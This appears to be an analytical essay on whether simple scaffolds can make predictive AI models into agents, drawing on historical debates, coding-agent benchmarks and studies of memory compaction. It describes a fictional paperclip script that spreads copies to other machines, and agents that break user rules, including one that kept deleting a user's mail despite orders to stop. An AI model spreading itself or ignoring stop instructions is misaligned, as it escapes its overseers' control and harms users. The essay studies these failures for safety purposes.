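# Can a cheap scaffold turn a non-agentic AI model into an agent?

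## The argument and its background

A scaffold is an ordinary computer program built around a trained AI model. It writes the model's input text, carries out the actions named in the model's output, stores the results and calls the model again. Many engineers call it a "harness". The model, also called "the weights" after the numbers that make it up, is the trained network itself. It maps an input text to an output text and does nothing between calls. Scaffolds matter for safety because several proposals for safe AI rely on models that only predict or answer questions. A recent example is Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, a system meant to explain the world without acting in it. A common objection is that a short scaffold can turn any such model into an agent. If so, the model's harmlessness on its own provides little assurance of safety.

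Suppose someone wants a restaurant table for six on Friday evening. If they type the request into a bare language model, it replies with a paragraph of advice (ring early, or try the Italian place by the station) and does nothing more. Now suppose someone adds a program around the same model without changing its weights. The program sends the model the goal, a list of permitted commands (search, open a page, fill in a form) and an instruction to reply with one of them. The model replies with a search, and the program runs it, adds the results below the goal and calls the model again. The model then replies with a command to open a restaurant's booking page, which has no table before ten. The program adds this result to the text, and the model replies with a command to try another restaurant.

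Agency means choosing actions over several steps to bring about an outcome, and adjusting them to what happens. A thermostat has a little agency, and a good travel agent has a lot. Agency in this sense does not require consciousness or desire. The model in the example is non-agentic on its own, because it only predicts or answers and nobody trained it to bring about outcomes in the world. The program and the model together form a scaffolded agent.

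Set out in full, the objection has four premises.

1. A capable predictor holds the knowledge needed to choose good actions.
2. A small program can add what the predictor lacks: a goal, a memory, tools and a loop.
3. The combined system then pursues the goal competently.
4. Someone will build it.

Therefore the non-agency of the weights guarantees little.

Premise 2 is about the cost of building a scaffold, premise 3 about how well it works, and premise 4 about whether people choose to build it. Short statements of the argument tend to merge these premises, often by using the word "trivial", but any one of them can fail while the others hold. A loop that takes an afternoon to write may repeat one failed command until the money runs out. A scaffold that works very well may take a research team two years to build. A scaffold that is both cheap and competent may stay unbuilt because the only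 firm that holds the weights forbids it. Premise 1 can also fail, since a network trained on text may have learned how people generally negotiate a lease but nothing about the particular landlord involved.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

The argument is older than language models. In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, spoke by telephone with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, about the Singularity Institute, a small research group on AI risk that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They continued by email for six weeks. In the record of the exchange, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), they argue mostly about Karnofsky's idea of a machine that works out what would follow from each possible action and only reports it. He sketched it in a few lines of code that go through the possible actions,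 predict the outcome of each, score it by what the user wants and keep the best action. The last line displays that action.

Within three days of the call, Tallinn objected that such a machine is unstable because someone could connect a trivial "master" program to it, on purpose or through a bug. He imagined a program that repeatedly queries the machine for the best data packets to send over the internet to reduce atmospheric oxygen. This example already contains most of the modern argument, with a one-sentence goal, a loop, and a single tool.

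Karnofsky came to accept that the conversion would probably be easy, but he continued to argue that people would be cautious about making it. At first he compared it to letting Google Maps drive one's car, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Ten days later Tallinn asked whether adding a main loop would be rather trivial, and Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely." He still thought that a loop able only to send packets might achieve less than a well-funded person with a body. By late June his case was that software stays a tool until people decide to connect it to something that acts, which they do only once they are confident that it is safe. Tallinn expected competition to erode this caution, because rival groups would want their machines to spend less time waiting for a human. He thought there was less than a 10% chance that the first artificial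 general intelligence (AGI, a machine that matches people across intellectual work) would be a safe reporting machine that nobody used to make another kind. Karnofsky thought they disagreed much more about philosophy and how people would behave than about computer science.

So both sides largely accepted premise 2 from the start and disagreed about premise 4. Karnofsky turned out to be wrong about "tempting", at least, because within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023 hobbyists had put it in a self-running loop called Auto-GPT.

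Karnofsky made the idea public in 2012, in a long critique of the Institute. The relevant part circulated on its own as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. It describes a tool and an agent as two short lists of instructions. Both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for a user, including the likely consequences of A and the next-best actions, whereas the agent executes A. *Tools versus agents*, by the mathematician Stuart Armstrong, illustrates the appeal of the scheme with an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering. It might come up with two plans, to kill everybody or to cure all diseases. If the AI only displays the plans on a screen, a person can reject the first.

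Karnofsky argued that tools had advantages beyond giving a human a veto. Neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to maximise anything, so he saw no reason to expect deceptive summaries. He also thought tool mode was the natural default for AGI, because nearly all existing software runs that way or easily can. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that a programmer who did so would be ignoring ordinary prudence, and would be unlikely to apply a theory of friendly AI either. He proposed security against such programmers as the remedy.

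His description also suggested a reply. If a tool and an agent share their first step, and programmers can separate the second, then turning a tool into an agent takes one instruction. Commenters on the post saw this immediately. One remarked that existing software already includes scripts that watch servers and send mail by themselves, so the technology for a tool AGI would also be the technology for an agent AGI. Others brought up the stock market, where an adviser that displays its tips competes with programs that trade in milliseconds. The discussion that followed weakened that comparison by pointing out that human traders with software still dominated on slower timescales.

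Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Institute, also replied. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a later retrospective, lists among his main points that tool AI is not trivial to build and that it is not obviously how AGI should or will come about. The retrospective dates the tool–agent distinction to 2012, but its substance, including the Google Maps example, is in the 2011 emails. Karnofsky had suspected that the distinction might be one reason experts in the field seemed so unworried about AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) reported that getting to know those experts better had changed his view.

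Karnofsky's tool contains a step that computes the best action for a stated P, and converting it into an agent means replacing "display" with "execute". A language model predicts text and has no such step, so the scaffold has to write P into the prompt as a sentence and treat a likely continuation as a good action. Under premises 1 and 3, that continuation is a good action. The early exchanges provide no evidence for or against this, because both men were discussing a machine they had defined as a superb forecaster.

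### Armstrong and Gwern on why tools turn into agents

In Tallinn's version a person thinks of adding the loop, whereas in Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* the idea comes from the tool. If someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach some goal using only the resources its owner controls, a good plan will make good use of those resources, including the AI itself, which is unusually powerful. So for almost any goal, the best available plan is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and the cleverer the AI, the better the plan. Armstrong did not expect the output to be so blunt in practice. It might be a complicated scheme that turns the tool into an agent as a side effect, or one that has people consult the tool so often, and follow it so faithfully, that it is effectively an agent.

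A commenter objected that a tool given a finite task and told to stop would have no reason to produce an agent, because an agent would not stop. Armstrong replied that "suggest a plan and stop" puts no limit on what the plan contains. That seems right, but it doesn't answer a second objection, that he had specified no actual system. He said he could describe a toy case in which a tool's top plan is to become an agent, and that the real question was how far the toy case generalises. It generalises only to a planner that includes itself among the resources, which requires some representation of what it is and how its owner could run it. The owner must also carry out the plan. Where those conditions hold, the argument strengthens premise 4, because the person who builds the agent no longer has to come up with the idea and only has to follow the tool's advice.

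In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools, first on economic grounds and then on grounds of intelligence. This is different from the scaffold argument, though their conclusions sound much the same and people often cite the essay as if it made that argument.

The economic half of the argument concerns the delay that human review adds. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if one part of a process takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. If a human reviewer accounts for half the time a trading system needs for a decision, p is 0.5 for the machine's part, and even an infinitely fast machine can at most double the overall speed. As the machine improves, the reviewer becomes the bottleneck, and eventually a source of error too. In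 "advanced chess", where a human and a chess program play as a team, strong players at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as small as a misclick.

In the other half of the essay, Gwern argues that acting makes a system better at gaining knowledge. A learner that can pick its own data, decide how long to compute or run its own experiments will learn more from less. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can never do worse than a tool, because it can always decline to act and so behave as one. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when to decline.

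None of this shows that a small program can turn a finished predictor into an agent, because Gwern's agents learn to act by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, so their agency is in the weights. If the claim about intelligence is correct, it counts slightly against premise 3, since a predictor in a loop would compete poorly with a system that had learned by acting. The essay does support premise 4, because, as Gwern says, people want to arrive at their destination and directions are only a substitute. A developer responding to that demand may write a scaffold or train an agent from the start, and the essay gives more reason to expect the second. One remark also supports premise 1. Gwern had thought the danger of planning processes inside a tool was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a model trained purely to predict text, proved so good at imitating agents.

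### Veedrac's paperclip script

The forecaster of 2011 was imaginary, but GPT-3 was a real text predictor, trained on a great deal of writing about people pursuing goals. Scott Alexander applied the old argument to such systems in *Practically-A-Book Review*, his commentary on a dialogue between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, a researcher then at OpenAI. Ngo had proposed a planner that solves only hypothetical problems. Yudkowsky replied that such a planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from the dangerous kind. Alexander explained the phrase by imagining GPT-∞, a model like GPT-3 except that its predictions are perfect. If prompted with the opening of a story about what a malevolent superintelligence did in our present situation, it would write out each step correctly. It must therefore contain an accurate model of such an agent, and someone would only have to connect that model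 to an output device. Alexander allowed that nobody might ever do so, and he thought the case milder than many others because the AI is not trying to make the connection itself. The thought experiment assumes premises 1 and 3 by stipulating that the model's predictions are perfect.

Veedrac, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, answered Alexander in 2022 with *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a story that uses a finite model. The model is a text predictor that its builder has good reason to trust. It has no wants, no memory, and no conception of itself as a particular thing in the world. Each pass through the network amounts to perhaps ten seconds of human thought, and the model has no access to facts outside its training data and prompt. But its intuition is "a good standard deviation or two" better than that of any human who has ever lived.

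The builder asks the model for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow. The model's answer is to buy them online. The builder asks for a better way and gets a short shell script, a list of operating system commands. The script opens with a fixed preamble, which states that it is part of a script to get the most paperclips by tomorrow and gives the command for querying the model. The first call to the model adds a request for a list of ideas, one per line. A loop then calls the model afresh for each idea, requesting code to implement it, and passes whatever comes back to `eval`, a command that executes text as code.

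The script is a small scaffold. The preamble states the goal, the shell is the tool, and the loop works through the list of ideas. The script has no memory, so the result of running one idea isn't passed to the call that handles the next. It therefore can't adjust to results, which is a large part of agency. Veedrac still calls the script an agent because it has a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it, but it is perhaps fairer to say that it has low-grade agency.

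In Veedrac's story, the builder reads the script and declines to run it. The story then describes what might have happened otherwise. The code might crash because one wrong assumption breaks a subprogram and the error travels upwards. It might be a nuisance, placing many orders or failing to authenticate them. Or one of the model calls might note that the whole effort lacks coordination and suggest a task, such as measuring the remaining time and passing it on to later calls. Another call then rewrites the parent program to do this. The new version includes further calls that propose improvements to itself, and within moments a tree of programs has spread to every machine that has a login command in the shell's history. One branch starts to keep its results in a database on disk. This memory lets it outperform the other branches and shut them down, although the underlying model is no more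 capable than before.

The first half of Veedrac's story is persuasive, and the story is an excellent illustration of premise 2. A system with no hidden motive to become an agent can still output one, because an agent is a good answer to the question. Banning self-reference doesn't prevent this, because the model can recommend the same script with another model in the loop. The agent part can be crude, "a bunch of janky generated scripts loosely tied together", as long as it keeps calling a capable model.

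The catastrophic ending, however, assumes that the model is competent at every step. Veedrac explains the tree's robust error handling by saying that any sufficiently smart model can foresee that programs fail. That is easy to foresee, but finding out why a particular program failed is a different skill, and the story assumes the model can do it with a few seconds of thought per call and no record of earlier attempts. The script also gives some cause for doubt. Veedrac points out that its command for querying the model is invented, because the model has no information about how anyone runs it. The printed version also misspells a variable name. The loop reads each idea into one variable and then inserts another, so a real shell would send the model a request that leaves out the idea to be implemented. The error may well be Veedrac's own rather than part of the fiction, but either way one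 missing letter would prevent the catastrophe unless something in the loop detected it. Veedrac acknowledges the fragility, lists the crash first among the possible outcomes, and gives no odds. The outcome of a real loop depends on the model inside it and can be tested by running some loops.

The ending in which nobody runs the script deserves more weight than it usually gets. Veedrac concedes that the code would be harder to leave unrun if an intelligent agent were trying to get it run. Here the code is only text in a terminal, and nothing pushes the reader to run it. That is a real benefit of a non-agentic model, though it lasts only while the reader stays cautious.

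### Goal agnosticism

Some people who work on predictive models accept nearly all of this but still think a model with no goals in its weights is worth having. They call such a system "goal agnostic", which *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* defines by two conditions. First, a random sample of the system's behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimiser that resists correction. Second, the system has no unconditional preferences about the state of the outside world, and any preferences one can ascribe to it concern only which output to produce for a given input.

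The second condition alone does not make a system safe, as the *FAQ* shows with a box that contains two programs. InertBot does nothing, DevilBot tries to bring about the worst possible outcome, and a switch on the box selects between them. The box has no unconditional preference about the world, because its behavior depends on the switch, yet it is plainly unsafe. A language model's switch is the entire prompt, so it has far more positions. The *FAQ* describes a switch with 10^500 positions, one of which is DevilBot. Nobody has measured that number, but it illustrates that the first condition matters because someone has to search for the bad setting.

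On this account, a model without goals can be the core of a system that has them. If someone prompts a strong predictor with the record of a grandmaster's game, it will produce winning moves. The simulated player has preferences about the board, but the network simulating it would continue a recipe just as readily. The goal belongs to the whole system of network, prompt and the program that makes the moves, not to the network alone. The *FAQ* accepts that if someone conditions a strong predictor to produce only sequences that bring doom, "doom will be brought." Goal agnosticism describes what the weights do by default and doesn't limit what people can build with them.

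Its defence therefore has to focus on premise 4. The *FAQ* argues that people will mostly not want to turn such a model into a single-minded maximiser, because they cannot specify the goal well enough. The stronger the optimiser, the more it exploits whatever the specification left out, and the user sees a useless result long before a fatal one. The *FAQ* also considers a case very close to Veedrac's, in which someone asks for a really good recipe and gets a script that would launch a powerful successor agent. It replies that a model able to write that script can also infer that nobody who asks for a recipe wants such a script, so a sensibly prompted system will not offer it.

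This is a fair reply to the accidental version of the scaffold argument, but it is much weaker against the deliberate version. A person who wants an agent will ask for one, and will usually want something well short of a single-minded maximiser, such as a program that books a table, or one that fixes software and checks that it runs. The *FAQ* itself acknowledges that added agency often helps with ordinary tasks, and that in a competitive setting those who compete will outdo those who hold back.

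## The loop and the tools

Coding agents are the best-documented scaffolded agents, because many developers publish their agents' source code and a project's own tests show whether a repair worked. They also need little scaffold. The pseudocode below is a complete scaffold, except for the functions that contact the model and run a command.

```
history = [instructions, list_of_tools, task]
repeat up to max_steps times:
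    output = model(history)
    add output to history
    if output contains no command:
        return output
    command = parse(output)
    result = run(command)
    add result to history
return "step limit reached"
```

The first line builds the prompt, the text the model reads. It contains general instructions, a description of each permitted tool, and the task string, which describes the agent's goal in ordinary language. The program sends the prompt to the model and searches the reply for a tool call, meaning output that the program can execute as an action, such as a shell command or a web request. If it finds one, it runs it and repeats the cycle, as in the restaurant example. Otherwise, it treats the reply as the final answer and stops.

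*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same sequence in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. A tool call in Codex is a short structured record with the name of a tool (`shell`), a command (`cat README.md`), a folder to run it in and an identifier. The program runs the command and adds a second record with the same identifier and the file's contents.

Suppose the task string is "Make the failing test pass" and the project contains a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. A run might go like this.

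| Call | What the model writes | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `pytest -q` | Runs the tests and adds the report to the history. Eleven tests pass and one fails, because `is_leap(1900)` returned True. |
| 2 | `cat dates.py` | Tries to print the file and adds the error message, "No such file or directory". |
| 3 | `grep -rn -A1 "def is_leap" .` | Searches the project and adds the two lines it finds in `src/dates.py`. Line 13 is `return year % 4 == 0`. |
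| 4 | `sed -i '13s/== 0/== 0 and year % 100 != 0/' src/dates.py && pytest -q` | Edits line 13, reruns the tests and adds the report. The test for 1900 passes, but the one for 2000 now fails. |
| 5 | `sed -i '13s/!= 0/!= 0 or year % 400 == 0/' src/dates.py && pytest -q` | Edits the line again, reruns the tests and adds the report. All twelve pass. |
| 6 | "I corrected the rule for century years." | Finds no command, shows the sentence to the user and stops. |

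At each call the model receives the whole history and produces a likely continuation. The second call continues from the first only because the program has added the first command and its result to the input. Bolin reports that Codex is designed to send the full conversation with every request, although OpenAI's servers could store it. If a programmer removed the loop, the same model would produce `pytest -q` and the run would end there.

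The change of course at the third call, however, comes from the model. The program added "No such file or directory" mechanically, as it would any other text, and the model could have responded by writing the same command again. At the fifth call, the model had to work out from a test report that its own repair was too broad. So the program repeats the calls and executes the commands, but choosing each action and adjusting to events depend on how well the model predicts what a competent programmer would type next. This is why the cost of the scaffold (premise 2) doesn't determine the competence of the whole system (premise 3).

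Because the loop resends the history at every step, a run of n steps that each add k tokens (the word fragments that models read) sends k × n(n + 1)/2 tokens in total. Fifty steps that each add 1,000 tokens send almost 1.3 million. Bolin acknowledges this quadratic growth and explains that servers avoid most of the extra computation by reusing their earlier work on the unchanged beginning of the prompt.

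### How much code an agent takes

The closest program to this pseudocode in actual use is mini-SWE-agent, from the Princeton and Carnegie Mellon researchers who built an earlier, larger agent called SWE-agent. Its only tool is bash, a standard command-line shell. According to the project's description, the agent itself is about 100 lines of Python, with "a bit more" for the parts that connect it to a model and a computer. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) points out that the program extracts commands from the model's text, so a model can work inside it without training in a special format for tool calls. That was true of version 1, but version 2 uses the special format, according to SWE-bench, the benchmark project that runs mini-SWE-agent to compare models.

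*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects published results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in Python projects, each with hidden tests that check the repair. With Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, mini-SWE-agent resolved 384 problems (76.8%). OpenHands, a much larger scaffold with a file editor, a web browser and an interactive Python session, resolved 388 (77.6%). Chance could easily produce a four-problem difference, since the standard error of either score is about 1.9 percentage points. The comparison is also loose because the mini-SWE-agent run let the model reason at length before answering. At a medium reasoning setting, the score was 74.4%.

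The benchmark has since lost credibility. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). A model that partly remembers a fix needs less help finding it, so this exposure may make the gap between small and large scaffolds look smaller than it is. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 33.9% with mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% with Codex CLI.

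Premise 2 survives even if we allow generously for all this. A competent programmer can write a working scaffold in a day, and it will sometimes perform about as well as one that a team has developed for years. But the hundred lines depend on things other people built, including the shell, the operating system and the model. The model matters most, because Claude Opus 4.5 is not a pure text predictor. Guo and colleagues describe how developers increasingly train models to plan, use tools and recover from errors, and a scaffold this thin leaves nearly all of that to the model. The result therefore doesn't show that a scaffold can be this small when the model lacks such training.

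Most scaffolds in use are bigger and more varied. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and recorded, among other things, how many tools the model can call and what determines the next step. Seven of the 13 illustrate the range.

| Agent | Tools the model can call | Who chooses the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Aider | 0 | the user |
| Agentless | 0 or 1 | the program |
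| AutoCodeRover | 8 | the program, between stages |
| mini-SWE-agent | 1 | the model |
| OpenCode | 18 or more | the model |
| SWE-agent | 3 to 35 | the model |
| Moatless Tools | 15 to 37 | the model |

The number of tools an agent has is a poor guide to what it can do. A single shell lets a model read, search, edit and run files, and agents with dozens of tools mostly split those same activities among more tools. Moatless Tools, for instance, has six tools for searching.

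Rombaut considers who drives the loop a more fundamental question, and it bears directly on agency. With Aider, the user chooses the files and the model proposes edits to them, which comes close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool. But Aider also has a small loop that runs the tests after an edit and, if they fail, sends the errors back to the model without asking the user, up to a set number of times. Agentless has no such loop. It takes the model through ten fixed stages, generates 20 candidate repairs by default and selects one by majority vote. In nine of the 13 agents, the model chooses the tools and controls the exploration. Going from Aider's arrangement to theirs requires changing only the program around the model, although a model may handle one much better than the other.

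These projects are also evidence about premise 4, because they show that people can build the loop and the tools without a laboratory. OpenCode, an open-source assistant from the software group SST, had about 135,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub when Rombaut examined it. Stars work like bookmarks and don't measure how many people use a project, but they suggest wide interest. Four of the 13 agents, Aider, Cline, Moatless Tools and DARS-Agent, come from independent developers. Guo and colleagues list OpenClaw, Auto-GPT and OpenHands among the open platforms on which people can build their own agents.

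The caution that Karnofsky predicted in 2011 appears in some popular tools but not others. OpenCode runs commands directly on the user's machine, without a sandbox (a sealed environment that limits what a program can touch). Codex CLI restricts access to files and the network. It also has a second model rate the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100, and it blocks any call rated above 80.

### Where the loop breaks

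When people first put language models into loops, some expected scaffolding to bring rapid, almost effortless progress, perhaps even AGI. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, reports that this has not happened, but adds that a simple scaffold captures most of the available benefit in most applications. The pseudocode helps explain why the expected progress didn't come, because several of its lines work only if the model behaves sensibly.

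The failures are easiest to see with small models. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) built a scaffold for open models of one to nine billion parameters, which fit on a single consumer graphics card. (Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights, and the largest models have far more.) They compared it with three existing scaffolds: OpenCode, Block's goose, and agent-mini, a lightweight loop of about 3,000 lines. Each of the four scaffolds ran four models on 18 tasks, such as cleaning a data set or planning a software release, for a total of 288 runs. A program scored each run from 0 to 1 by checking the files the run left behind.

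Mingbird averaged 0.886, against 0.631 for goose, 0.479 for OpenCode and 0.405 for agent-mini. With the smallest model, which has about two billion parameters, Mingbird scored 0.821 and the next best scaffold scored 0.271. OpenCode, a popular scaffold, ranged from 0.017 with that model to 0.896 on the same tasks with a model of 35 billion parameters.

Most of the lost marks came from runs that ended before the model made a serious attempt. With the smallest model, 53 of the 54 runs under the three older scaffolds stopped within two minutes, although they had at least 90 minutes, and 31 of the 54 scored zero. In 21 of OpenCode's 72 runs across all the models, the model never called a tool. The fifth line of the pseudocode allows this because it ends the run after any reply without a command, whether the model has finished the job or only described how it would do it.

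Malformed tool calls can end a run in the same way. If the model leaves out a bracket or invents a format, the parser may crash, or it may miss the command and treat the reply as a final answer. Scaffolds guard against this in different ways. Rombaut found that mini-SWE-agent adds an error message to the history so that the model can try again, while AutoCodeRover makes a second model call to convert a plain-English request into a structured one, with up to five retries. Only three of Mingbird's own 72 runs had argument or parsing errors.

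Repetition was much more common. Mingbird intercepted repeated actions in 34 of its 72 runs. A text predictor may be especially prone to repetition, since a history that contains the same command five times makes a sixth a likely continuation. Larger models can also repeat actions. Rombaut cites a study by Bouzenia and Pradel of three coding agents, in which failed runs showed repetitive cycles of actions that did not adapt to the results.

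Counting repeated tool calls can miss a cycle. Mingbird counts consecutive calls to the same tool and consecutive calls with identical arguments. It first sends the model a reminder, and it disables the tool only when both counts are high enough. In one run of a later version, the model loaded a set of instructions on writing reports, then a set on software architecture, then the first again. It kept alternating between them from step 196 until it reached the limit, and it never wrote a file. The program sent reminders because the model kept calling the same tool, but it never disabled the tool because the arguments kept changing. Wang and Huang tried a stricter rule but rejected it because it also stopped runs in which it was reasonable to consult several sets of instructions.

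Mingbird's main remedy for early stopping is a program that checks the work. When the model claims to have finished, the scaffold looks for the promised files, compares the work with the plan and runs any tests it finds. It rejected at least one such claim in 40 of the 72 runs, and 36 of those 40 still ended with at least half marks. Wang and Huang tested the checks by switching off five of the six on 18 new tasks with the smallest model. The average score fell from 0.861 to 0.710, a loss of about 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.25). They also tried adding an instruction to verify every required file before finishing. This made no detectable difference to the gap between Mingbird and the other scaffolds, so a small model apparently needs a program to enforce the check.

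The headline figures deserve some caution. Wang and Huang wrote the 288-run test suite themselves, and on nine of the tasks with the smallest model, a later build of Mingbird scored 0.788, against 0.914 for the tested build. The margins were narrower on τ²-bench, an independent set of simulated customer-service conversations. With a four-billion-parameter model, Mingbird scored 0.856, the benchmark's own basic agent 0.791 and OpenCode 0.737, but Mingbird's version included some extra help with repeated and badly formatted calls.

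The failure counts are harder to dismiss than the ranking, and they make it less clear that a scaffold is cheap. A hundred lines may be enough around a strong model, but Wang and Huang needed about 12,000 lines and many special mechanisms to make a weak one behave in ways that a stronger model does without them. Less capable models need more scaffolding. Still, two people can write 12,000 lines, and no company can refuse access to the small models, since they have open weights and run on a laptop.

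### When a fixed pipeline does better

Even when the loop runs without breaking, letting the model choose each step can make the results worse. Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, tested this on static analysis, which means examining a program's source code without running it. The analysis tool Joern can find, for example, which methods pass user input to a database, but users must write their queries in a specialised language that few people know. Narasimhan compared three ways of using a language model to get from a question in English to the correct result.

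In the first method, the model wrote the query itself. In the second, it filled in a form with fields for the type of question and the places where the data starts and ends, and an ordinary program turned the form into a query. In the third, a tool loop, the model had five analysis tools and up to ten steps to gather information and write an answer. Each model attempted each of the benchmark's 20 tasks three times with each method.

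Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters, gave the correct result in 58.3% of attempts with the form, 43.3% when it wrote the query directly, and 25.0% in the loop. The loop used about eight times as many tokens as the form on average and never solved a task that the form could not. The order was the same for two smaller models, with seven and eight billion parameters, which both scored 35.0% with the form and 15.0% in the loop.

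The large model's loop often failed because it kept calling tools for more context without getting nearer to an answer. In 8 of 60 attempts it reached the step limit with nothing to report. At other times it found the right result and then misread it. The small models answered after about three steps, often before they had enough information. Narasimhan discarded the loop results for a fourth model, Llama 3.3 70B, because 36 of 60 attempts failed through limits on the model provider's service or tool calls that the software could not parse. Narasimhan suggests that small errors accumulating over several steps explain much of the loop's poor performance, but the experiment did not isolate that cause.

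The comparison favours the form in some respects. Narasimhan wrote both the 20 tasks and the program that translates the forms, and the program covers every task. Much of the expertise is therefore in that program, and a question outside its scope would need new code. The scoring was also stricter for the loop, because its answers were free text. More lenient scoring raised Qwen's loop score to 35.0%, still the lowest of the three. These are also older open models, less skilled at using tools than the best current systems, so the size of the gap may be different for those systems.

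The trade-off between the two designs does carry over. The fixed pipeline was more accurate because a person had already worked out the steps and left the model only the part that requires understanding English. A developer can do this for a known family of questions, and can then get better results from a system with less agency. The steps for fixing the leap-year bug couldn't be worked out this way, because nobody knew in advance which file to open or that the first repair would break another test. Narasimhan makes the same exception for exploratory work, where the model's ability to plan and improvise is useful.

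## Memory kept outside the model

The leap-year repair took six calls, and its history would fit on a page. A job that lasts for hours produces a far longer history, and the model stores none of it. Each call reads the model's weights without changing them, which is why Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, describes language models as stateless functions. Apart from some randomness in the choice of words, the output depends only on the weights and the text of the present call. Servers can reuse computation from earlier calls to save time, but this adds no information.

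Any continuity therefore has to come through the prompt, as with the `history` list in the pseudocode. In a survey of scaffolded models, Lin, Sheng and colleagues (2024) divide such a system into the weights, which change only through training, and the prompt, tools and program code, which people can edit directly. Memory is usually in the editable part.

When the history gets too long, the program can replace the older part with a summary, usually written by a model. Engineers call this compaction. The model can also use a tool to save notes in a file ("date tests pass, time zones not started") and open the file again later. A third method is retrieval, in which the program stores many passages, searches them for ones relevant to the current step and pastes the best matches into the prompt. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, traces much of this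 work to two systems from 2023. MemGPT treated the prompt like a computer's working memory and the store outside it like the computer's disk. Generative Agents, which simulated human characters, ranked stored observations by how recent, important and relevant they were.

A scaffold can store skills as well as facts. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, kept a library of programs that had worked so that it could reuse them in later tasks. The system could become more capable without any change to its weights. Chen and colleagues point out that skill libraries in general need a reliable way to tell which attempts succeeded, because a library that fills up with plausible failures makes the agent worse.

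### An instruction lost in a summary

Suppose an assistant works through a company's mailbox in 2,000 steps, and each step adds 500 tokens to the history, for a total of a million tokens. If the context window (the most text the model can read in one call) holds 200,000 tokens, the history fills it at step 400. The program then has a model compress the history into a 2,000-token summary and continues from there. That leaves room for another 396 steps, so the program has to compress the history again at steps 796, 1,192, 1,588 and 1,984.

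A window of a million tokens would avoid this but use more tokens in total. By the formula in the previous section, resending the growing history at every step would total about a billion tokens, and the five compactions cut that to about 200 million.

Near the start, the user wrote, "Never send email to anyone outside the company." That sentence is about ten tokens long, or one part in 20,000 of the history at step 400. If the summary divided its space in proportion to length, the rule would get a tenth of a token, so it stays in the summary only if the summarising model picks it out as important.

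At step 30, someone asked the assistant to forward a draft contract to an outside lawyer. The assistant declined because the rule was in the prompt. The summary at step 400 might read: "Sorted 370 messages. The draft contract is in the Legal folder. The outside lawyer is still waiting for a copy." This is accurate and useful for the remaining work, but it omits the rule. When the request arrives again at step 410, the assistant sends the contract. The next compaction works from this summary, so the rule cannot be recovered unless the program has kept the original text elsewhere.

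The scenario, though not its numbers, comes from *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026). The *Horizon Gap* survey relies on this study, which is by a different Chen, for its warning that compaction can erase safety constraints. The study tested seven models on nine tasks. In each task, a rule appeared early, routine work followed, and a later request would break the rule. A program checked whether the model's tool call had the forbidden effect. With the full history in the prompt, no model broke a rule in any run. After a single compaction, models broke a rule in 30% of runs. The rate was 59% for the two worst models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, and zero for GLM-5.1.

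Chen traced the violations to the missing text. The models never broke the rule when it was still in the compacted history (90 cases), but they broke it in 38% of the 315 cases where it was missing, some of which included text planted to push the rule out. GLM-5.1's perfect score depended on its own summaries. When it had to continue from summaries that DeepSeek's model had written, it broke the rules in 53% of runs on the five tasks with company-specific rules.

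Violations of those company-specific rules, such as a spending limit or the ban on outside email, rose from zero to 50%, while violations of general norms, such as not disclosing a customer's personal data, rose to 6%. Models often refuse to break general norms even when the prompt doesn't mention them, because training has built that refusal into the weights, whereas the company's rule about email exists only in the prompt.

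Chen deliberately forced the summaries to be short, so the 30% figure doesn't estimate how often office assistants misbehave. Raising the limit from 15 words to 300 cut violations from 28% to 7%. Each model also had only 27 runs per condition. Many scaffolds never compact the system message, a block of standing instructions at the top of the prompt, and after compaction the models did not break any rules placed there. But long jobs involve more than one compaction, and the violation rate reached 78% after four.

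Violations returned to zero when the program copied the rule back into the prompt word for word after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens. The fault is therefore in the scaffold, and a few lines of code can fix it as long as somebody can say in advance which sentences are rules. This doesn't work for constraints that the user only implied, because the program has no sentence to copy.

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, described what looks like a real case in a February 2026 post that Willison (2026) reproduces. She had asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest what to delete from her inbox, but to take no action until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the instruction to wait disappeared in the process. The agent began deleting her mail and continued despite several messages telling it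 to stop, and she had to run to the computer to halt it.

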